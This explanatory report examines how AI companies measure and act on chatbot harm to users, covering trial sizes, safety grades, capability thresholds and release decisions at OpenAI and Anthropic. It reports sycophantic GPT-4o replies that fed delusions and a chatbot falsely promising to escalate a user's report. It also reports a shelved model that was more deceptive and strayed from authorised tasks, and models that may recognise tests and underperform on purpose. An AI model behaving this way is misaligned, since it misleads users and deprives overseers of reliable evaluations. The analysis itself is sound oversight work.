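The best way to check tests with simulated users is to see whether they predict what happens with real ones. OpenAI could make this check with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm but showed no increase in undesirable replies in an online trial. These results conflict only if the trial was large enough to detect an increase. Suppose the old model's replies to real users in danger were bad 1% of the time and the new model's 2% of the time. To detect that difference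 with the same significance and power as before, the trial would need about 2,300 relevant replies from each model. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show such danger, so each model would have to answer about 4.6 million messages to give that many relevant replies.

That is a small amount of traffic for ChatGPT, but more than a brief trial with a few thousand users would collect. The calculation also treats every reply as independent. Replies to the same person tend to resemble each other, so a trial would need more replies than calculated. If a company publishes the number of relevant replies in its online trial, readers can judge whether a finding of "no increase" is informative.

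Conversation length also matters. ImpactBench cites a study in which 15 leading language models performed about 39% worse, on average, when they received the same instructions over several turns instead of all at once. The study measured success at tasks rather than effects on people, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way over 100 turns as it does over six.

### Definitions and models change during a study

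Even if a company solves all of these problems and publishes a reliable prevalence, the next year's figure may not be comparable. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not match past ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. For example, its estimate for possible psychosis might rise from 0.07% to 0.10% if it widened the definition to include milder delusions. At 900 million users, the weekly count would then rise by 270,000 people, even if nobody's health had changed.

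Companies can avoid this by applying the old and new definitions to the same conversations once. In this example, the new definition gives a figure 1.43 times as large. If it gives 0.11% a year later, dividing by 1.43 gives about 0.077% under the old definition, which is a real rise of 10%. The conversion assumes that milder cases have grown at the same rate as severe ones, so it works best over short periods. When a company replaces its automated judge, it should likewise have both the old and new judges grade a fixed set of replies.

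Keeping the chatbot itself constant is harder. OpenAI's safety documents cover new or updated models in June, August, September and October 2026. A year-long study that began in June would have measured at least four models by autumn, and its results would describe a mix of models that was no longer available. University researchers are slower still because they must get ethical approval and recruit participants before they start.

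One remedy is to keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for the length of the study. This is reasonable while the company doesn't know which version is better for people, but hard to justify once it believes the old one is dangerous.

Researchers can also study features that outlast any one model. Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot increased attachment. That finding is likely to stay useful after the model they tested is retired, because developers will still have to decide how warm to make the next one. Similar trials could vary how readily a chatbot agrees, how much it remembers or whether it ends long conversations. The size of the effects may differ in a more capable model, so researchers would have to repeat the trials from time to time.

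### Harms that build up slowly

Some effects, such as lost skills, take years to appear and may be too small for any one person to notice. A trainee lawyer who has AI draft every contract may work faster today but be unable to spot a dangerous clause five years later. Her conversations with the AI would look successful, and the problem would not appear in hospital or police records.

ImpactBench cites research that associates AI use with deskilling, over-reliance and weaker critical thinking. As with distress, the association doesn't show that AI use causes these problems, since people who already struggle with a task may hand more of it to a chatbot.

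It is also unclear when losing a skill counts as harm. Sharma and colleagues don't consider it disempowering for people with GPS to lose the ability to navigate by the stars, because they can still understand their situation and act on their values. By that standard, the lawyer's loss matters if she can no longer tell whether the AI's contract protects her client. Before researchers can count the losses, they have to decide which skills people still need, which depends partly on how reliable AI becomes.

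A tiny average effect can matter a lot across a large population. Suppose a chatbot lowers everyone's score on a test of judgement by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for anyone to notice. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the original average rises from 2.28% to 2.39%. Among 900 million users, that is about a million more people with very poor judgement. Detecting such a shift would take a trial with about 39,000 people in each group, followed for as long as the effect takes to develop.

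The most practical way to study lost skills is to test people without AI at regular intervals, starting before they depend on it. A hospital could have its junior doctors diagnose a set of cases unaided every six months, and introduce an AI tool in randomly chosen departments first. Such a study has to start early, because once nearly everyone in a profession has trained with AI, researchers will have no comparable group to use as a baseline. Zhao and colleagues could still pay ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks, but that wouldn't restore a skill the users had never learned.

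### What better access would solve

Many of these obstacles exist because different organizations hold the information. AI companies hold the conversations and know which version each person used, deployers know what they did with a model's output, and health services know who became ill. Access to those records, with consent and strong privacy protection, would let outsiders see what happened after a conversation ended and check flagged cases, definitions and changes over time. This would take considerable time and resources. Anthropic found its pilot with outside researchers slow and resource-intensive even though they saw only aggregated results.

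Rare harms would be hard to measure even with access to complete records. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a detector would still produce mostly false alarms unless its specificity improved. A trial of a harm that affects one person in 10,000 would need hundreds of thousands of people in each group, no matter who ran it. Complete records also would not separate the effects of a chatbot from the reasons people use it. That requires randomly assigning people to different versions, which only the company can do for a commercial chatbot. Slow harms would still take years to appear, and clinicians would still disagree about what a good reply looks like.

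## How far has human-impact assessment spread across the industry?

Only AI companies can run some of the most useful studies of chatbots, so how much anyone learns about harm to users depends on how many companies do this research and publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic both test how their new models treat people at risk. Most available comparisons of the other large developers cover other kinds of safety work.

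### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November 2026. Anthropic announced its model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The two companies also publish evidence about people outside their system cards, so the table includes their other research.

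| Kind of evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | System card, 17 November 2026 | System card for Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| Behaviour tests | System cards, 3 September, 7 October and 26 October 2026 | System cards, 1 and 22 September 2026 |
| Usage measurement | Estimates of users in distress, October 2025; online comparison of two models, August 2026 | Disempowerment study, January 2026 |
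| Human studies | Month-long trial with MIT, 2025 | Biology uplift trials, most recently of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Outcome data | Medical errors at Penda Health, 2025; no known count of harm to ChatGPT users | None known |

Behaviour tests have become a regular part of both companies' releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, covers biological weapons and hacking alongside user wellbeing, child safety and mental health. On child safety and mental health, the model did about as well as its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier, also covers user wellbeing, under the heading "Safeguards and harmlessness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists a chapter with the same name in his review of the November card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

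Evidence from real users is much more sporadic. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional attachment are more than a year old. ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's introduction of MentalHealthBench. The share of users in distress could also have risen or fallen a lot.

Behaviour tests can't fill this gap because they concentrate on difficult cases. OpenAI's September card shows that GPT-6 Astra handles teenagers' conversations about eating disorders better than the previous model did, but it doesn't show how many teenagers get a harmful answer.

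### How outside experts grade nine companies

The AI Safety Index covers more of the industry, with nine companies in its Summer 2026 edition. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew best. The table shows the three areas most relevant here.

| Company | Has published a safety framework | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
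|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | No | F | D− | C− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F |

Despite their name, the grades for current harms mostly don't measure AI's effects on people directly. Four of the nine indicators are scores on public safety benchmarks, which test the model alone. Three more cover watermarks on AI-generated material, users' privacy, and whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

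The other two indicators are new in this edition. One covers publicly reported safety incidents and how the company responded. The other covers military use, including which systems the company supplies to armed forces and what policies and safeguards apply. Both move the index closer to real events, but neither requires a count of people hurt.

A company's record of incidents can change its grade considerably. Meta got a D− for current harms, below Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, after reviewers pointed to its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. xAI failed after reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale. But the public record depends on how closely reporters watch a company, so Alibaba's C− is weak evidence that its models do less harm than Meta's.

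The institute acknowledges that its method probably understates harm. It names psychosis, self-harm, wrongful deaths and the loss of independent thinking among the effects that benchmarks miss, and plans to cover such harms better in future editions. None of the 37 current indicators records whether a company tests for emotional reliance or estimates how many of its users are in distress. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, which covered whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

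So a poor grade doesn't show that a company publishes nothing about its effects on users. Meta reports HealthBench scores, for example, and Google DeepMind gave Transluce access to study its app. Neither fact shows how thoroughly either company checks its own products for harm to people at risk.

The index is more informative about human uplift trials, which have their own indicator. No company had run such a trial on the flagship model that the experts assessed. Even Anthropic, the developer with the most experience of these trials, had published results only for earlier models. One reviewer called the omission "a big threat vector".

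### Who runs the tests in system cards

It also matters who runs the tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. That works out to about seven evaluations per card, roughly two of them from outside the company.

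The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped test. Their other funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, but if one funder stopped funding work on a subject, several companies could lose their outside check on it at once.

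The percentages count evaluations of every kind, so they don't show how many of the outside tests assessed effects on people. The AI Safety Index also criticizes how little independent review its experts found. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

### What 186 release reports cover

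A larger study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), scored what developers say about the social effects of their models in 186 release reports. It covered seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the work of the people who label data and moderate content.

A report scored 0 for a subject it left out and 1 for a vague statement, such as a claim that the developer checks for bias. It scored 2 for concrete results but little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the results. Developers averaged 0.72, while outside evaluators averaged 2.62.

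That gap exaggerates how much more careful the outside evaluators are. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed papers from those searches, so a paper about bias would hardly ever score 0 on bias. A developer's report was scored on all seven subjects. A report that earned the top score of 3 on two subjects and ignored the other five would average about 0.86, which is still above the developers' average. The developers' low average is therefore better evidence that they leave subjects out than that they test badly.

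The 2026 conference version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* draws on 248 third-party sources, more than the preprint, and reaches the same conclusion. It also stresses that outsiders can't fill every gap, because only developers know where their training data came from or who moderated it. Estimates of distress among users also depend on information that only developers have.

The average for reports published at release fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, when developers released 22 of the models in the study. It recovered to 0.66 in the third quarter, but that average covers only 11 models. Different companies publish in different quarters, so neither figure is good evidence of a trend across the industry.

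Comparing successive models from the same developer is more reliable. Meta scored 3 on bias for Llama 2 in July 2023 and 1 for Llama 4 in April 2025, though it still scored 3 on environmental costs. Google's score on environmental costs fell from 2 for Gemma 2 to 0 for Gemini 2.5 a year later. Across all developers, the average environmental score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Companies had once reported these costs in detail, so a lack of methods can't explain the decline.

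Interviews with developers in September 2025 suggest some reasons. One person at a for-profit company said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies reported nothing on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. The first person also said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

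Sensitive content, such as toxic language, got more attention than other subjects. Interviewees said it was easier to define and measure, and that companies understood the danger to their reputation. Reuel and colleagues did not choose the interviewees to be representative, so their comments can explain the pattern but can't show how common each motive is.

The same motives could favour tests for self-harm. A chatbot that encourages a suicide can bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, whereas few customers will notice that a system card omits carbon emissions. A company might therefore report less on bias while doing more about users in crisis.

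Reuel and colleagues studied properties that developers can assess without knowing how anyone will use a model. They excluded effects on people and society, such as misplaced trust or inequality, because these depend on deployment, so they did not test whether companies are moving from testing capabilities to assessing effects on human safety. Their data also end in the third quarter of 2025, just before OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among users. Their findings are a reason to doubt that companies will report whatever matters to society, but not evidence that human-impact assessment has declined.

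The study also shows how much a company's ranking depends on what is assessed. Anthropic, which got the best grade for current harms in the AI Safety Index, averaged 0.51 for social-impact reporting, below DeepSeek's 0.77. Anthropic did better than DeepSeek on bias and sensitive content but scored 0 on environmental costs and close to 0 on privacy.

### The case for capability thresholds

Companies' frontier safety frameworks are the strongest evidence that they have not moved away from capability testing. Under these policies, a company generally lists the dangerous things a model might do, defines one or more levels of capability for each, and tests new models against those levels. When a model reaches a level, the company has to apply the safeguards specified for it.

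OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI rated both of its November models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, according to its assessment quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first externally released model to reach High for self-improvement.

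Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, though it admitted some uncertainty. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos and released the same model to the public as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

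OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra because it was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Before release, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all of its tool use and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The company paused internal work that didn't comply. The model's card doesn't list any self-harm test result that would trigger similar measures. OpenAI runs those tests to check that the model meets the company's "safety bar", but doesn't state what score would fall below it.

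The argument for acting on capabilities is that outcome data would reveal a catastrophic risk only after the catastrophe, and could mislead regulators until then. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, the same as a product certain to kill 1,000 people. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, the outcome data for the model would show no deaths, and regulators could conclude that it was safe.

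According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, sometimes for $50 or less. The decision to restrict it didn't require measuring harm from real attacks. A capability test also gives a company a clear stopping point, because a model that really can't help with an attack doesn't need safeguards against doing so.

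That reasoning depends on the tests finding what a model can do. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and he worries that models may deliberately underperform. If they do, a low score could be falsely reassuring. The problem could also affect behaviour tests, since a model that recognises that a suicidal user is simulated might treat that user more carefully than a real one. It affects measurements of real conversations much less, so a company worried about dangerous capabilities has good reason to invest in those measurements too.

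The index's reviewers found that companies seldom express their thresholds in numbers, so outsiders can't tell what result would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is one of the clearer ones because it refers to a sustained doubling of the pace of development. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to deployment decisions.

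### Harms that the thresholds miss

Even precise thresholds would miss most of the harm described in earlier sections, because a chatbot doesn't need a dangerous capability, such as expert knowledge of biology, to agree with someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on them. One of the index's reviewers objected to an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said that companies didn't discuss how they chose which risks to include.

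More capable models can be less harmful. In Transluce's tests, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and mania far more often than much more capable models did two years later. A policy that adds safeguards only as models become more capable would have been strictest with the safer models. Another reviewer said psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots may be cases where alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, works "too well", because the model goes so far to please the user.

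Defenders of the frameworks can reply that the frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes and that other policies should deal with everyday harm. That division is reasonable if the other policies are equally firm. At present, companies have published commitments to act if a model reaches a biological threshold, but they usually have discretion over what to do if a new model reinforces more delusions than the previous one.

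Companies could narrow that difference without weakening the existing thresholds. A framework could require a fix whenever the rate of bad replies to suicidal users exceeded a published limit, with clinicians checking a sample of the replies. Choosing the limit would be uncomfortable because any number above zero would look like permission to harm some people. But a company that refuses to state a limit still accepts some rate of bad replies in practice, and road and drug regulators already make such choices.

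Google DeepMind has taken a small step towards this kind of assessment by adding manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Manipulation is an effect on people's judgement rather than a weapon. But the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a threshold for persuasive skill may poorly predict how much a model changes people's minds in ordinary use.

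### Do the two kinds of testing compete?

Some evidence suggests that companies may have to choose between preventing catastrophes and studying everyday harm. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed, from a nonprofit developer, said there weren't enough researchers to evaluate social impacts, and another interviewee said designing new methods was extremely time-consuming.

The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card also gives a rough idea of priorities. Mental health tests with simulated users take up less than a page and the under-18 tests about two, while the chapters on alignment and on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning run to about 50 pages. Page counts are a crude measure, since a mature test may need only a short table and a new problem needs more explanation. Even so, someone checking OpenAI's work would have much more information about misaligned behaviour than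 about mental health.

Capability testing and human-impact assessment both grew during 2026. OpenAI introduced its first dedicated under-18 tests in August and MentalHealthBench in September, while it was preparing safeguards for its first model at the Critical level. This suggests that the two programmes do not draw on one fixed budget. They also need different specialists, since a psychiatrist who writes criteria for a suicide test would not otherwise be assessing a model's knowledge of pathogens.

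Capability tests and human-impact assessments can use many of the same tools. Simulated users and automated judges can test for both dangerous advice and emotional reliance, and software that searches conversations for attempts to build weapons can also search for delusions. A large human trial could measure both whether a model helps people do harm and whether it makes them overconfident. Sharing these tools would make each additional assessment cheaper.

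Capability testing and human-impact assessment are more likely to compete for time before a launch and for the attention of the people who approve it. A single team may have a few weeks to test a model, and executives can discuss only so many results. If companies published staff numbers and budgets for each kind of work, readers could see whether one was losing out. Without those figures, the law gives some idea of which tests companies would keep under a tight deadline. Because California's SB 53 requires published assessments only of catastrophic risk, a company short of time could drop its self-harm tests without breaking that law.

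## Do findings about harm change what companies release?

A self-harm test protects people only if a bad result leads the company to fix, limit or delay the product. Companies rarely explain such decisions in public, but OpenAI has explained several, so most of the well-documented cases between April 2025 and November 2026 involve OpenAI.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too agreeable. It flattered people, but also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

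Staff had run automated tests of the update, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. They also ran safety tests, including some on suicide and health, but the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people and compares their reactions.

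The automated tests generally looked good and users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. No launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

The testers' warning may have been more explicit than that. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone called the update too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on New York Times reporting. The update had won its A/B tests because users came back more often. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, experienced staff noticed a problem that the measurements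 had not detected.

Part of the problem came from training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The final check, an A/B test, also counted users' approval, so it shared a weakness with the training. Anthropic later found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average, which suggests that other companies could make the same mistake.

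OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and users liked the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models earlier and publish the known limitations of small updates. These changes address what went wrong in April, but OpenAI still decides how bad testers' impressions have to be before it stops a launch.

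OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the update.

Restoring the old version didn't end the problem. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world depended on him. With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed more than a million words of the conversations. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. His analysis doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw such flags at the time.

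Brooks eventually realised what had happened and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. The chatbot replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which Adler describes as a false promise. A user who wanted to report harm could therefore have wrongly believed that he had done so.

### Lawsuits and the changes that followed

In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot gave him detailed instructions, romanticised suicide methods and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, they also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content without intervening. If that is true, the main failure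 was that nothing happened after the software detected the danger.

Seven more suits followed in California in November, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" or fuelled delusions, according to Particle News' *OpenAI says 1.2 million weekly chats involve suicidality*. They include claims over the deaths of Zane Shamblin and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey.

In October 2024, a Florida mother had filed a similar suit against the companion chatbot maker Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The table lists the main legal events alongside the companies' safety changes.

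| Date | Legal or regulatory event | Safety change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Florida suit against Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces new safeguards |
| May 2025 | – | OpenAI promises that behaviour problems can block a launch |
| August 2025 | Raine suit against OpenAI | OpenAI describes its safeguards and planned improvements |
| September 2025 | FTC questions seven companies about chatbots and children | OpenAI pledges parental controls and distress alerts |
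| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 on companion chatbots | OpenAI expands its standard tests; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's restriction takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle the Florida case and others | – |

The Raine suit can't have prompted OpenAI's promise in May to block the launch of models that behave badly, because the family had not yet sued. It could have sped up the tests for emotional reliance, which OpenAI was already researching in May but didn't promise to make standard until October.

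The timing of companies' changes can't show that the Florida suit caused them, because the FTC's orders, California's law and a great deal of press coverage came in the same few months. Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats a year after the suit but only seven weeks after the FTC's orders, so the regulator may have had more influence than the family. The suit's effect on Google is even harder to trace, because the chatbot in the case was run by another company.

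Comparing companies helps a little. Anthropic received no FTC order in September 2025 but also tests how its models treat people in distress, so a company can do this kind of testing without being under legal pressure itself. It may still be acting because a competitor was sued. Internal emails and meeting notes would be much better evidence of why companies act than a timeline, and lawsuits are one of the few ways to obtain them.

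Companies can also reverse safety changes. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* reports that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's content restrictions in February 2025, then tightened them sharply after the August suit. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He announced plans to let verified adults have erotic conversations with it. Altman did not give the lawsuit as a reason for the restrictions, but both it and mental health concerns may have mattered.

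### Who reads the alarming conversations

The allegation about 377 flagged messages raises the question of who should act on a flag. In August 2025, OpenAI said its small team reviewing threats to other people might refer a case to the police if someone was in imminent danger of serious physical harm. The company was not referring self-harm cases, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

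In the Pulitzer Center investigation of OpenAI's overstretched reviewers, a former reviewer named Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. According to the headline, the team reads users' chats "too late to help". Delay matters more here than in most moderation work, because a reviewer can still ban a fraudster after a week but may be unable to help a suicidal user by then.

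A small team would fall behind, as a rough calculation shows. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implies that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If reading each person's conversation took five minutes, a reviewer working 35 hours a week could cover 420 people. OpenAI would need about 2,900 reviewers, before allowing for false alarms, night shifts and the many languages people use.

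A company this large could hire that many people, but many users would hate having strangers read their most private conversations. OpenAI has instead relied mostly on improving the chatbot's replies and, for teenagers, on alerting parents. In September 2025 it pledged to alert parents if its system detected acute distress, as ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* reported. An alert lets someone who knows the child, and may be in the next room, decide what to do, but it may not arrive.

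### A release despite a worse self-harm score

By August 2026, OpenAI had the kind of test it lacked when it released the flattering GPT-4o. It therefore knew before launching GPT-5.6 Sol that the model failed three times as often as its predecessor in simulated self-harm conversations.

OpenAI released the model anyway, citing the online trial that showed no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to keep monitoring after launch. The decision could have been right, but the system card doesn't show whether the trial was large enough to detect an increase.

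OpenAI handled dangerous capabilities differently in the same system card. It ran four tests of whether the model could help a novice solve problems in a biology laboratory, and compared the scores with thresholds it calls "indicative". The model exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI continued to treat it as High capability and applied the safeguards for that level. OpenAI gave no such threshold for the self-harm score and referred only to a "safety bar", which it did not specify.

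The result for GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on where a company set that bar. These are four rules a company might reasonably adopt, with the result each would have given.

| Possible rule for release | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Self-harm score of at least 0.90 | Passes, with 0.901 |
| Self-harm score of at least 0.95 | Fails |
| No significant fall from the previous model's score | Fails |
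| No increase in bad replies to real users | Passes, if the online trial was large enough |

A company that waits to see the results before deciding how much harm is acceptable can nearly always choose a limit that permits the launch. No large developer appears to have published a limit on harm to users that would block a release.

A permanent limit of 0.95 could become stricter or looser without anyone intending it, because OpenAI keeps changing its policies, test conversations and automated judges. Companies could avoid this by publishing the rule for each release before running the tests, just as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before collecting data.

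### The model that OpenAI shelved

Seven weeks later, tests of a model's behaviour led OpenAI to shelve a release. Reuters (2026) reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

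OpenAI's users didn't wait long for other models. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and one for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Even so, shelving a flagship model a few weeks before its planned launch is costly, and OpenAI did it without pressure from public complaints, since nobody outside the company had used the model.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI overruled its own testers because users liked the update. One likely reason for the change is that OpenAI had now decided in advance that some alignment tests could stop a model. It had introduced these tests for GPT-6 Astra after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI may also have had no reassuring evidence to weigh against the bad results, whereas it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

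Deceiving a user harms that person's judgement, so alignment tests overlap with human-impact assessment. But the reported problems mainly concern whether OpenAI could control its model. No large developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because the model reinforced delusions or answered suicidal users badly.

### An outside warning about ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger protections and more controls for parents. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

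The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to stop marketing it. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no parental alerts arrived. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but others had got worse since the launch.

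According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), the chatbot also kept inviting teenagers to continue talking, even in a crisis, though it had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots often use for this. Platformer had noticed something similar a year earlier in a reply that OpenAI offered as a model of how to discourage emotional reliance. The reply ended by asking what made talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better than talking to people.

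OpenAI disputed the assessment, arguing that the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. That could be true of the alerts. Alerting parents to every worrying remark would produce many false alarms, so the system might wait for a pattern that a new account hasn't had time to show. But a parent who has linked an account probably expects an alert when a child explicitly mentions suicide. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing what triggers an alert.

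OpenAI's own under-18 results were better, but its tests grade only the model's replies, so a model can score well even when the product fails to send an alert to a parent's phone. On the day the institute published its rating, OpenAI issued a system card for its update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The card again included under-18 tests but lists no test of parental alerts in its contents.

Unlike the developers, the institute had defined five severe harms as "Red Lines". ChatGPT for Teens failed on three of them. An outside body can set such limits and publish the results, but it has no power to stop a release.

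### Why companies act, and why they wait

Engagement gives companies a reason to tolerate some of these problems. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success before the April 2025 update. An OpenAI report quoted by PolitiFact had warned that users might form social relationships with the AI and need other people less, but in August 2025 the company still promoted GPT-5 as feeling like "chatting with a helpful friend".

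Liability gives companies a reason to act on findings of harm, but perhaps a weak one. Suppose a friendlier chatbot would bring a company an extra $100 million a year and contribute to 20 deaths. If two of the families sued and each received $10 million, the company would still be $80 million better off, while if all 20 did, it would be $100 million worse off. How many families win depends on whether they find out about the conversations and can prove that they contributed to the deaths, and the company holds much of the evidence. Juries can also award far more. The $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety is nearly four times the company's gain in this example.

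Bad publicity can act faster than a court. OpenAI decided to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o amid a few days of public ridicule, whereas lawsuits take years. But publicity works best when a problem is easy to see. Screenshots of absurd flattery spread within hours, while a person who slowly comes to believe a delusion may tell nobody except the chatbot. Regulation could cover these less visible harms, and one developer told Reuel and colleagues that it is among the few reasons companies run social-impact tests. So far, though, none of the rules sets a limit on bad replies.

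A company can make its product safer without losing users. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT short summaries of warning signs from a person's earlier conversations, its replies became safer, with a 52% improvement in cases of possible harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between the versions with and without the summaries. Companies have little excuse for delaying such a change. The harder decisions involve features that people enjoy, such as warmth.

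The best argument for fixing problems after release is that some of them only appear then. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI argued that its tests can't predict every issue and that real use helps it find subtle ones. Holding back a model also has a downside if the old one is worse. GPT-5, for example, gave far fewer bad replies in difficult mental health conversations after its October 2025 update, and each extra week of testing would have left people using the earlier version.

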